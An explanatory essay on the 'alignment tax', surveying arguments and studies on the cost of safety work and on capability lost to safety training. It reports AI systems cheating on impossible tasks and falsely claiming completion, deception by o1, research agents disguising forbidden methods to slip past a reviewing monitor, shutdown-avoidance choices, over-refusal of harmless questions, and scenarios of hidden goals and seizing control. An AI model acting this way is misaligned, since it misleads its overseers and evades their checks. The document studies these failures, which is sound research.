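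Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that every developer could copy Anthropic and still be unsafe, because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from sufficient. He welcomes the commitment to evaluators, for example, but says the companies have not given them the full access they promised. He argues that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, encourages other companies both to copy its practices and to hurry toward superintelligence, which would bring the danger sooner. He also suspects that some candidates praise X because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of how much X matters to recruits.

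He accepts that imitation can do some good, since even inadequate precautions may lower the risk. Whether that benefit justifies a faster race depends on what developers could have done with more time. There is little evidence on how much imitation has reduced risk. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence of their long-term effectiveness.

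### Alignment that buyers can see and alignment they cannot

Customers can reward only the alignment they observe, and they may never see the behavior that leads to catastrophe. Some of that behavior is rare. A fault that occurs once in a million tasks has about a 1 percent chance of appearing to a customer who runs 10,000 tasks, but it would occur about a thousand times in a billion tasks. Other failures might not appear until a system is powerful enough to benefit from them. For example, a system that would seize control if it could, but predicts that an attempt would fail, may serve customers very well in the meantime.

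A comment on *Want to win the AGI race* argues, against Aschenbrenner, that commercial incentives push developers to make a system appear to do what users want, which is different from making one that robustly does so as it grows more powerful. The commenter expects companies to fix embarrassing failures and worries that they will then mistake the result for safety. Greenblatt describes a possible future in which AI systems conceal misaligned goals and never get caught. To developers, this future would look just like one in which alignment had succeeded.

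Some critics go further and say that the visible work does harm. One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that RLHF teaches models to avoid actions people can recognize as bad, which hides failures that researchers need to see. The commenter adds that RLHF makes AI more profitable, which encourages companies to build more of it. On this view, the supposed negative tax is a large positive one. The authors reply that without such training, models would explain to anyone how to make anthrax. That is a good case for using RLHF to prevent misuse today, but it doesn't address what the training hides in more capable systems.

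Buyers have trouble judging even ordinary differences in quality. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) tests an idea from economics, the "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Participants in its experiment decided when to rely on AI systems of uncertain quality. They learned from experience, but still used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Partial disclosure of quality helped them avoid the bad systems. Disclosure could therefore make more kinds of safety work profitable, but only for qualities that someone can measure.

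The best reply is that methods that improve the alignment buyers see may also improve the alignment they don't see. A model that learns to report a failed script honestly might also report more serious problems. Like researchers worried about catastrophe, businesses want models that follow instructions and want to know why a model gave a particular answer.

One possible method of this kind, suggested by a commenter on the negative-tax post, is to train models on large amounts of synthetic text that shows good values, or shows powerful AI systems obeying people. Developers already have commercial reasons to use synthetic data, so the method would fit their normal work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a related approach by adding synthetic data to a model's existing training mix. It reports better alignment, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities and no need for new algorithms.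 That tax is low rather than negative, but it may be low enough for a developer that already wants better alignment.

To test whether visible safety work has hidden benefits, researchers could compare versions of a model that have had different amounts of commercially useful alignment training. They would measure behavior that the training did not target and customers would not notice, such as cheating when the model has reason to believe nobody will check. If these hidden failures fell along with the visible ones, and kept falling in larger models, that would be real evidence of hidden benefits. If only the visible failures fell, the training would mainly be improving appearances.

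Such tests would have to become harder as models improved. Greenblatt finds misalignment most often on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, so an old set of tasks can make a new model look better aligned than it is. Developers would also have to keep the tests out of training, since they tend to improve whatever they measure. Claude Mythos Preview is a discouraging early example. Anthropic described it as by far its best-aligned model on nearly every measure it had, but it still cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks when clearly told not to. Greenblatt estimates that earlier models cheated at about the same rate, although he guesses that Anthropic was trying to reduce it.

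Tests on a weak system can't settle how a much stronger one would behave, so some of the most important work will have no paying customer. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends that governments and other public-interest institutions specifically support alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. Companies already have a reason to fund alignment work that improves their products.

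## The case that aligning superhuman AI will cost too much to pay while competing

The third view concerns systems that don't exist yet. Its proponents can accept that the alignment tax is low today, or that alignment is even profitable, because people can still check most of what current models do and can withdraw a model that misbehaves. They expect both safeguards to fail once AI systems are far more capable than their developers. The tax would then rise so much that no developer could align its systems and keep up with its rivals.

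### How much longer a careful project would take

In 2017, Yudkowsky estimated that alignment adds at least 50 percent or two years to development time, whichever is less. He was comparing two projects with the same ideas about how to build AGI and similar computing resources. One builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. By this estimate, the careful project takes at least 18 months if the reckless one takes a year, and at least twelve years if the reckless one takes ten. A developer that wanted a 95 percent chance of success would presumably need longer.

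Yudkowsky argues partly from other kinds of engineering. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs exceptional testing. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at 100 times the cost per line. Rockets would be far cheaper if explosions were acceptable. He adds that people who don't fully understand what they are building have to strengthen all of it, because they can't tell in advance which part will come close to failing.

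Yudkowsky also lists ways that caution could slow an AI project in particular. A careful project might train a second AI on different data to inspect the first, refuse to run its code on another company's computers, and have people approve every major action, which would limit how fast the system could work. It would also do by hand some of the work that a reckless project could leave to a self-improving AI. He thinks people underestimate such delays out of ordinary optimism. He recalls an experiment in which students' best-case forecasts were much the same as their average-case forecasts, and the results were usually slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts.

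This makes some delay very likely, but it supports the 50 percent figure less strongly. Yudkowsky chose examples in which safety took a lot of extra work, and he did not survey projects to find the typical amount. A developer with a lead of more than two years could also accept a two-year delay.

In *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* (2017), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a team that could have its AI improving itself within a year if it ignored safety. He asks what the team might discover that would force it to stop and rebuild. It might want an alarm for dangerous lines of thought but find that nobody can read the system's internal representations. It might try to stop the system from thinking about how to deceive people, and find that the system can no longer ask its programmers clarifying questions.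 Soares expects several of these problems to take many months each to fix. Removing only the symptoms would be quicker, but the alarms would eventually stop going off without the system having become safe.

The published introduction to the list concludes that a careful group needs to reach AGI more than a year ahead of its competitors. Soares later warned that his examples were narrow and that the real trouble would probably come earlier. Developers might see signs in a system's thoughts that it was trying to kill everyone, and not know how to change that. The alignment tax would then be total, meaning that developers could not align the system at all, at least until someone found a method that worked.

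### Work that more people cannot speed up

Hiring more researchers would shorten the delay only if they could work in parallel. Soares illustrates the problem with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. There is just enough time if AGI is 26 years away, but if something brings AGI two years closer, alignment fails, even if the same change lets researchers finish all 900 person-years of parallel work.

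Soares puts studying how models behave mostly in the parallel group, and work that depends on finding the right concepts in the serial group. He made up the numbers and says his actual view is more complicated.

This argument could be weaker if the AI systems doing the research think faster than people. A system that reasoned ten times as fast as a person might finish a 25-year piece of work in two and a half years, though running a thousand copies wouldn't shorten it. Soares's examples from the history of mathematics and physics suggest another obstacle, since some fields had to wait for a new generation of researchers who had learned better concepts from the start. It isn't clear that AI systems would need anything similar.

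Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He doubts that a year or two would be enough even if AI sped up the safety research, and he calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". Because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary, he thinks success probably requires an international agreement.

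Lifland doesn't say how many years he means or derive the claim from a model. His group has modelled how much delay particular restrictions would cause. One leading proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research. The group's median estimate is that this would delay full automation of that research by about two months, whereas by Lifland's account the problem needs years.

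### Why the cost could jump

RLHF works only as long as people can tell which of a model's answers is better. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano uses the example of city planning. A company can train an AI to produce plans that sound good to people. To train one that plans better than any person, it would need some other way to tell which plans were good, and trying them out would cost billions of dollars. A less careful rival could avoid that expense by selling the AI whose plans sound good.

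A method may also work on one generation of systems and fail on the next. Christiano calls a method scalable if it works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Many methods probably aren't scalable. For instance, if a training reward only roughly matches what people want, a weak system may behave well under it, but a stronger one can find and exploit the difference. Without a scalable method, developers have to pay for new alignment research every time their systems improve. If AI takes over much of AI research, those improvements could come very quickly.

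Some evidence suggests that tests can miss problems in new models. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It learned of a serious fault only after release, and has since added tests for the behavior the audits missed. Anthropic also found that one cause of the misalignment, biased reasoning, had become less common in its released models over time, so the evidence doesn't show that each new generation is harder to align.

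Developers of much more powerful AI systems may be unable to learn from their mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that science often recovers from bad judgment because later experiments expose the error. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea. But a developer that wrongly judged a superhuman system to be safe might release it and cause a catastrophe before anyone could correct the mistake. A careful developer would therefore have to give up the easiest way to learn, which is to release a product and fix whatever goes wrong, while a reckless rival could keep doing it.

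Finally, developers might have to give up the most useful designs. Christiano notes that developers can easily avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, and that the only question is how much they sacrifice. If nobody can align the most capable kind of system, the tax is the whole difference between that kind and the best kind that somebody can align. Christiano thinks it is very hard to predict the size of that difference. He also thinks a general decision to stop at human-level performance would be unstable, because it would last only while everyone with access to AI held back.

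### The case for a small overhead

Christiano nevertheless aims for methods whose cost rises more slowly than the cost of the systems they align, so that the share of resources spent on alignment falls toward zero. Suppose a developer spends $10 million of a $100 million budget on alignment. If the budget grows to $10 billion and alignment spending grows to $100 million, the share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent.

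This is a research target, not a forecast. Christiano says it may be impossible to meet, but he sees no fundamental obstacle and thinks there is a significant chance that researchers can meet it or come close. He argues that a demanding target also guards against wishful thinking, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a method could in principle have almost no alignment tax, but very hard to tell how large a substantial tax would become.

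Leike's answer is to have AI systems do the alignment research. The 1,000 percent tax in his example from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* means that an aligned AI needs eleven times as much computing for research that would otherwise cost 1 percent as much as developing the new system:

total cost = 1% × (1 + 10) = 11% of the new system's development cost

The result is affordable because the research was cheap to begin with. If the research cost 10 percent as much as the system before the tax, the same tax would bring the total to 110 percent.

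Leike's warning that a rising tax would compound applies here, because the AI that does the alignment research for each new system comes from the previous generation and carries that generation's tax. If the tax starts at 1,000 percent and doubles with each generation, the cost of the research rises from 11 percent of the new system's development cost to 21, 41, 81 and then 161 percent, so aligning the fifth generation would cost more than building it.

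The repeated payments would end if researchers found a solution that worked at every level of capability. Leike argues that all that matters then is whether humanity can raise enough money to find it in time. If the research would cost $1 billion untaxed, a 1,000 percent tax would raise the cost to $11 billion. The extra spending would be wasteful but affordable if $50 billion were available, whereas a budget of $5 billion would be too small. Leike concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for alignment research, though it would ruin a commercial product.

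He has since grown more confident. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he recalls that it wasn't obvious alignment would survive the large increase in reinforcement learning, which could have produced agents with hidden goals. Some early models trained this way did behave badly. OpenAI's o1 often deceived in tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on tests of its code. He still thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable, but says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that it hasn't been solved yet.

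Amodei also believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that the right choices can make its risks "very small". He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants to slow development but considers pausing it infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't say how much time or money the right choices would take, and the risks he has in mind include misuse as well as misalignment. Ryan Greenblatt is less hopeful. Transformer reports his view that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent.

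### Anthropic's test of automated researchers

Anthropic has begun to test whether AI can do this research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company had its model Claude look for ways to use weak AI models to supervise the training of stronger ones. In a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten known failures in small models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks.

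For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the small model on one chip, and submitted the result to a separate program that scored it. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, averaged over three to five public tests. The agents could not copy the behavior of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

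The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas on seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while the proposals of six researchers averaged 20 percent. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try again about 150 times and keep the best score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

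An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips. This supports Leike's assumption that the research can be inexpensive, at least for failures that researchers can already measure.

In a separate trial closer to Leike's plan, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models were close in overall ability, and Sonnet 5 chose its examples using the same kind of automated audit that produced the scores. The trial also covered only the ten failures, so a similar score does not mean that the two versions of Opus 4.8 were equally well aligned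 overall.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They measured only three kinds of capability and rejected a method only when the loss was statistically clear, so small losses or losses in other capabilities could have gone unnoticed. The agents also could not work on failures that nobody has a test for. The study's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title, which drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", describes the result more accurately.

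They also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by luck, but a few agents tried to disguise a forbidden method to get it past the AI that reviewed their plans. A monitor caught these attempts, though Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to evade it.

The most important limitation for competition is the speed of experiments. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. Some failures of more capable systems may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and measuring them would take many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

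### Research that people cannot check

Chen and colleagues chose failures for which a test could show whether a method worked. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that much of alignment research has no such test. They consider a plan similar to Leike's, in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. They argue that this plan could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

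Developers can't safely give a superhuman AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. They have to test for something else, such as honesty in artificial situations, and judge what the results imply. They must also combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Suppose four tests would each miss a dangerous system 20 percent of the time. The chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 20 percent if all four depend on the same mistaken assumption.

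Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI researchers to be harder to find. Training an AI to win human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time. People can catch many of these errors now, but the work will become harder to check.

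This challenges Leike's arithmetic more seriously than a higher estimate of the tax would. If nobody can tell which of several answers is best, using more computing to generate them won't make up for a performance tax. Developers would first need a way to train AI systems to do such work reliably. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two candidates. Developers could train systems on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, or they could break hard tasks into parts that are easier to check. Both approaches have unsolved problems, and the time needed to solve them may be a large part of the tax.

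Their argument doesn't show how often such errors would occur or how much they would matter. A developer might also find a solution that people can check but could not have invented, as often happens with mathematical proofs.

### Comparing the estimates

The estimates use different units, and most of them are arguments or assumptions.

| Source | Date | Estimate | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
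| Yudkowsky | 2017 | At least 50% more, or two years if less | Development time | Argument from other engineering projects |
| *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* | List written in 2017 | More than a year | Lead over rivals | Argument from imagined failures |
| Soares's toy model | 2022 | At least 25 years | Time for serial research | Invented numbers |
| Lifland | December 2026 | "Many years" | Slowdown | Judgment |
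| *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* | 2017 | Falling toward 0% | Share of resources | Research target |
| *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* | 2022 | 11% | Share of a new system's development cost | Arithmetic from assumed numbers |
| Amodei | November 2026 | "Very small", with the right choices | Remaining risk; no cost given | Judgment |
| Chen and colleagues | August 2026 | Up to 48 hours for five agents | Time to reduce one known failure | Measurement on small models |

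The only measurement covers failures that people already know how to detect, in models much weaker than the ones in dispute. It makes a low tax on that kind of work more believable, but it doesn't show whether the tax on the remaining work is also low. Some of the other estimates are compatible with each other. For example, alignment could take 11 percent of a developer's budget and still delay its system by two years if the research had to happen in sequence.

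A developer in a close race might manage the 11 percent easily but find the two years impossible. Leike writes that if alignment research can't keep up with capability, AI progress would have to slow down or pause, which he expects to be a very difficult coordination problem.

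## How much capability does safety training cost?

For models that already exist, researchers can measure the performance tax. They test a model before and after its safety training and subtract:

measured tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any gain as a tax of zero, so its measure of the tax is never negative.

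Points on a test don't tell a developer what it would cost to make up the loss. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike converts the loss into the extra computing that the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice as much computing, which is a 100 percent tax. In his second example, the model needs four answers on 10 percent of tasks, and he gives the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. By his own definition it should be 30 percent. The unaligned model would have written one answer to each of those tasks anyway, so only three of the four are extra:

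10% × (4 − 1) = 30%

The conversion assumes that someone can pick out the better answer and that the aligned model still answers correctly some of the time. Generating more answers can't recover an ability that training has removed completely.

### The early results

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on sample answers and rankings from about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). As the model learned to follow instructions, it got worse at reading comprehension, translating French into English and choosing the most plausible ending for a passage.

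Mixing in pretraining data, so that the model kept training on its original task, reduced the drop in performance on every test. InstructGPT even surpassed GPT-3 at choosing the right ending for a passage, though it still lagged behind in reading comprehension and translation. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior lost much more of the improvement in InstructGPT's answers and never fully restored its reading scores.

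Contractors still preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. The main RLHF run used less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining.

However, InstructGPT's losses are weak evidence of how much capability a model loses when it is trained to be cautious, because they came from training it to follow instructions, including harmful ones. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that OpenAI did not train InstructGPT to be harmless. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, its answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

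In Anthropic's experiments, the tax depended on model size. Askell and colleagues tested models on Python programming with a prompt that set up a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better with it. Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern with RLHF. After training for helpfulness and harmlessness, small models' average scores across seven tests of knowledge and language fell sharply. The average scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models rose when the prompt contained no examples and stayed about the same when it contained some.

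That difference suggests that RLHF taught the larger models to recognize what kind of answer a test requires, without adding much knowledge. Examples give a raw model the same information. These averages compare the trained models with raw ones, not with the helpful-only models that a competitor skipping safety training would sell. Bai and colleagues did train helpful-only models, and found them far easier to provoke into harmful answers.

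They warn that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, did find a clear tax in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters. They repeatedly had the model write several answers to each prompt, then trained it on the answers that a reward model scored highest. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension steadily declined, while its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues call these declines forgetting.

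Every remedy tested gave up some of the reward. One of the simplest, averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF, was among the most effective. With equal weights, a parameter that training moved from 0.2 to 0.6 ends up at 0.4. Giving more weight to the earlier model restores more of its old abilities but loses more of the alignment. Averaging also beat mixing pretraining data into RLHF on two of three tests, even when the mix had four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data. That was still only about 0.01 percent of the model's original pretraining data, so it left out most of what the model had learned.

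### Large losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training these models to refuse harmful requests could undo most of what they had learned. Their main example was s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using two sets. Every refusal in DirectRefusal came after the same short reasoning, while those in SafeChain came after longer reasoning about the particular question.

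DirectRefusal training reduced the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully from 60 percent to under 1 percent. But the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent, below the 40.8 percent it had scored before it was trained to reason. On one mathematics test, its score dropped from 92 to 49 percent. SafeChain reduced the average only to 56.3 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers 31 percent of the time. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips, so a safety method that requires very little computation can still severely reduce capability.

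Leike's conversion gives a rough idea of the size of this tax. If the DirectRefusal model had the same chance of success on every question, and someone could always recognize a correct answer, it would reach 54 percent with two tries per question and 69 percent with three. It would therefore need between 100 and 200 percent more computing to get back to 63.4 percent. The real figure is probably higher, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions.

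Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other 32-billion-parameter models. Both scored about 15 points lower on a graduate-level science test after safety training with DirectRefusal. After training with SafeChain, one of them, LIMO, scored 8 points lower on the same test, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But their experiment simplifies what developers do. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model inspired the experiment, says its final stage of training aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. Training on refusals alone is a particularly damaging method. The models in the experiment lost capability even though they were larger than Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model, which improved, so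 the content of the training probably made the difference.

### How refusals damage reasoning

Sun, Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for part of the damage:

1. The same parameters support many abilities at once.
2. For each refusal in the training data, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. It then adjusts the parameters to make the refusal more likely.
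3. Some of these adjustments also make the correct steps in a mathematics problem less likely.
4. The refusals contain no mathematics problems, so nothing in the training corrects the loss, and it builds up from one adjustment to the next.

A model with only two parameters shows how this works. Suppose the gradient of its mathematics error is (1, 0), which means that raising the first parameter makes its mathematics worse. The gradient of its safety error is (−3, 4). Training moves the parameters a small distance, η, in the opposite direction, so it changes them by η × (3, −4). The resulting change in the mathematics error is approximately:

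1 × 3η + 0 × (−4η) = 3η

The same step made the model safer and worse at mathematics. If the safety gradient had been (3, 4), the step would have improved both safety and mathematical ability.

Besides conflicting gradients, another possible cause is that DirectRefusal repeatedly trains the model to produce the same brief thought, and the model may then reason too briefly on problems that need many steps. That would explain why SafeChain did less damage. However, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites other work in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and capability, so length alone can't explain the difference.

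Huang and colleagues suspect that training does less damage when the text resembles what the model would have written itself. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and training on it lowered the related DeepSeek model's science test score by only 1 point in their experiment. But it also improved that model's safety less than DirectRefusal did.

### Remedies and their results

Three methods limit the capability lost in safety training. Mixing in earlier training data helps preserve the model's abilities, because losing them would increase its training error. Averaging the model's weights from before and after safety training partly reverses every change, including the useful ones. A third method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training.

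Sun, Zhang and colleagues use orthogonal gradient projection, which removes the part of each safety adjustment that would affect chosen capabilities. They calculate gradients from small samples of ordinary tasks, then subtract the part of the safety gradient that lies along those directions. In the example above, this turns (−3, 4) into (0, 4). To a first approximation, each step then leaves the mathematics error unchanged and reduces the safety error by 16η instead of 25η.

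They tested projection on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two open models already tuned to follow instructions. Ordinary two-stage safety training lowered Qwen's average across six capability tests from 56.9 to 51.8 percent, while training with projection lowered it only to 55.0 percent. Projection helped most with following precise instructions, where Qwen's score fell from 64 to 52 percent without it but stayed at 64 percent with it. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen did slightly worse with projection than without it. Projection also preserved more of Llama's capability, but Llama scored 46 percent on one safety test, compared with 59 percent after ordinary training.

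The paper's summary measure, "average gain", makes the method look better than these scores do. Projection raised Qwen's average gain from 34.0 to 42.7 percent, but the measure averages percentage changes across both safety and capability tests. About 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points come from a test of short factual questions on which Qwen scored 3.03 percent with projection and 0.53 percent without it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores.

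Projection also protects only the abilities that researchers think to include. When they protected helpfulness alone in a version of the Qwen experiment, the model's score on the factual questions fell from 3.3 percent before safety training to 1.9 percent after it. Adding examples of truthfulness restored the original score. A developer can't list every ability its customers will value, so some losses could go unnoticed.

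Sun, Liu and colleagues use a more selective projection in SAVeR². They change the safety gradient only when it conflicts with reasoning, so they would leave (3, 4) unchanged and keep its benefit to both safety and reasoning. They also train the model on mathematics, code and safety together, and reward it for reasoning about whether a request is malicious. They prove that, to a first approximation, no safety adjustment harms reasoning on the training problems. Smaller errors can still build up over many steps, and the proof doesn't cover abilities outside those problems.

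Their results fall slightly short of their claim to eliminate the tax. Average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose a little for their models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For the one with 7 billion, the average fell from 65.5 to 64.8 percent, and its score on one coding test fell by 6 points. Projection and the ordinary reasoning problems both helped keep the losses small. Without projection, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower in mathematics and 1.2 points lower in coding. Without the reasoning problems, it scored 2.5 points lower in mathematics and 3.6 points lower in coding.

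These capability tests also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, which customers would notice. After SAVeR², the 7-billion-parameter model refused 48 percent of harmless questions that looked dangerous, up from 5 percent before. Extra training on such questions reduced this to 22 percent but made the model slightly less safe. Judging by the identical safety scores, the claim to have eliminated the tax is based on the version that refused 48 percent.

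*Alignment Pretraining* instead adds examples of good behavior during a model's initial training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one version, about 1 percent of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems acted well in high-stakes situations. When asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it, this version chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary base model. Most of the difference remained after both models had the same fine-tuning.

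The documents reduced the average score on seven capability tests from 49 to 45 percent. Adding them only near the end of training reduced it to 47 percent. The researchers call this a minimal tax and say MMLU scores remained largely consistent, but those scores fell from 53 to 47 percent in the two versions that added the documents late. Because each training run took about 20,000 chip-hours, the researchers could not repeat the runs to find out how much of the difference was chance.

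### How far the evidence goes

The main results differ mostly by method. Tests vary between studies, so only rows from the same study can be compared. The two SAVeR² rows are an exception, because their tests also differ.

| Study and method | Model | Safety result | Capability score | Tax in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | Harmful answers: 60% to 1% | 63.4 to 32.5 | 30.9 |
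| Huang and colleagues, SafeChain | s1.1-32B | Harmful answers: 60% to 31% | 63.4 to 56.3 | 7.1 |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues, ordinary training | Qwen2.5-7B | Resistance to harmful requests: 45% to 96% | 56.9 to 51.8 | 5.1 |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues, projection | Qwen2.5-7B | Resistance to harmful requests: 45% to 97% | 56.9 to 55.0 | 1.9 |
| *Alignment Pretraining*, documents throughout | 6.9 billion parameters | Misaligned choices after fine-tuning: 34% to 9% | 49 to 45 | 4 |
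| Sun, Liu and colleagues, SAVeR² | 7 billion parameters | Average safety score: 44% to 93% | 65.5 to 64.8 | 0.7 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues, SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | Safety of reasoning and answers: 47% to 78% | 86.6 to 85.3 (MMLU only) | 1.3 |

Some of the larger Anthropic models and two of the SAVeR² models improved after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore goes too far in defining the safety tax as a loss that fine-tuning for safety "will inevitably" cause. Its claim that the remedies it covers still leave a slight loss is more convincing. Together, the studies suggest that developers can teach models to refuse most harmful requests while losing a few points on standard tests, and that a careless method can cause a loss many times larger.

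But differences of a point or two may mean nothing. One of the mathematics tests in the SAVeR² study has only 30 questions, so a model with a 50 percent chance of answering each correctly would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), in which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. It also reports that on 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, the best models now score so close together that small gaps are weak evidence of a difference in ability. A tax could be hard to detect on such a benchmark and still matter in more difficult work.

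Most of the recent studies use open models far smaller than the ones that leading companies sell. If Bai and colleagues are right that larger models lose less capability, these studies may overstate the tax on those models. But large models also do things that these tests don't cover, such as working for hours without supervision, and nobody knows whether safety training does more harm to performance on such tasks. The 671-billion-parameter experiment is the exception on size, but its main comparison includes only one test of general capability.

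Most of these studies treat safety as refusing harmful requests, which is a more serious problem for the argument about alignment. Some of those requests are trivial. Huang and colleagues, for example, counted a request for a Spanish swear word as harmful. Even when the danger is real, refusing is mainly a safeguard against misuse, and a model could refuse every dangerous request and still deceive its developers. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to measuring an alignment tax, but its models only chose between two written options, so it doesn't show what they would do if they could act.

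### What a decisive test would compare

Developers are in the best position to settle the question, but they seldom publish results for a matched model without safety training. They could start with one leading model, fresh from pretraining, and fine-tune three versions with equal computing and equal care:

- a helpful-only version, trained to be as capable and useful as possible;
- an aligned version, which also learns to be honest and to do what its developers intend when it expects no check;
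- a guarded version, which has the same alignment training and also learns to refuse dangerous requests.

The difference in capability between the helpful-only and aligned versions would be the performance tax. The further drop in the guarded version would be the capability lost to refusals. Because all three versions would use the same total computing, the result would include any capability the developer could have gained by using its safety computing for something else.

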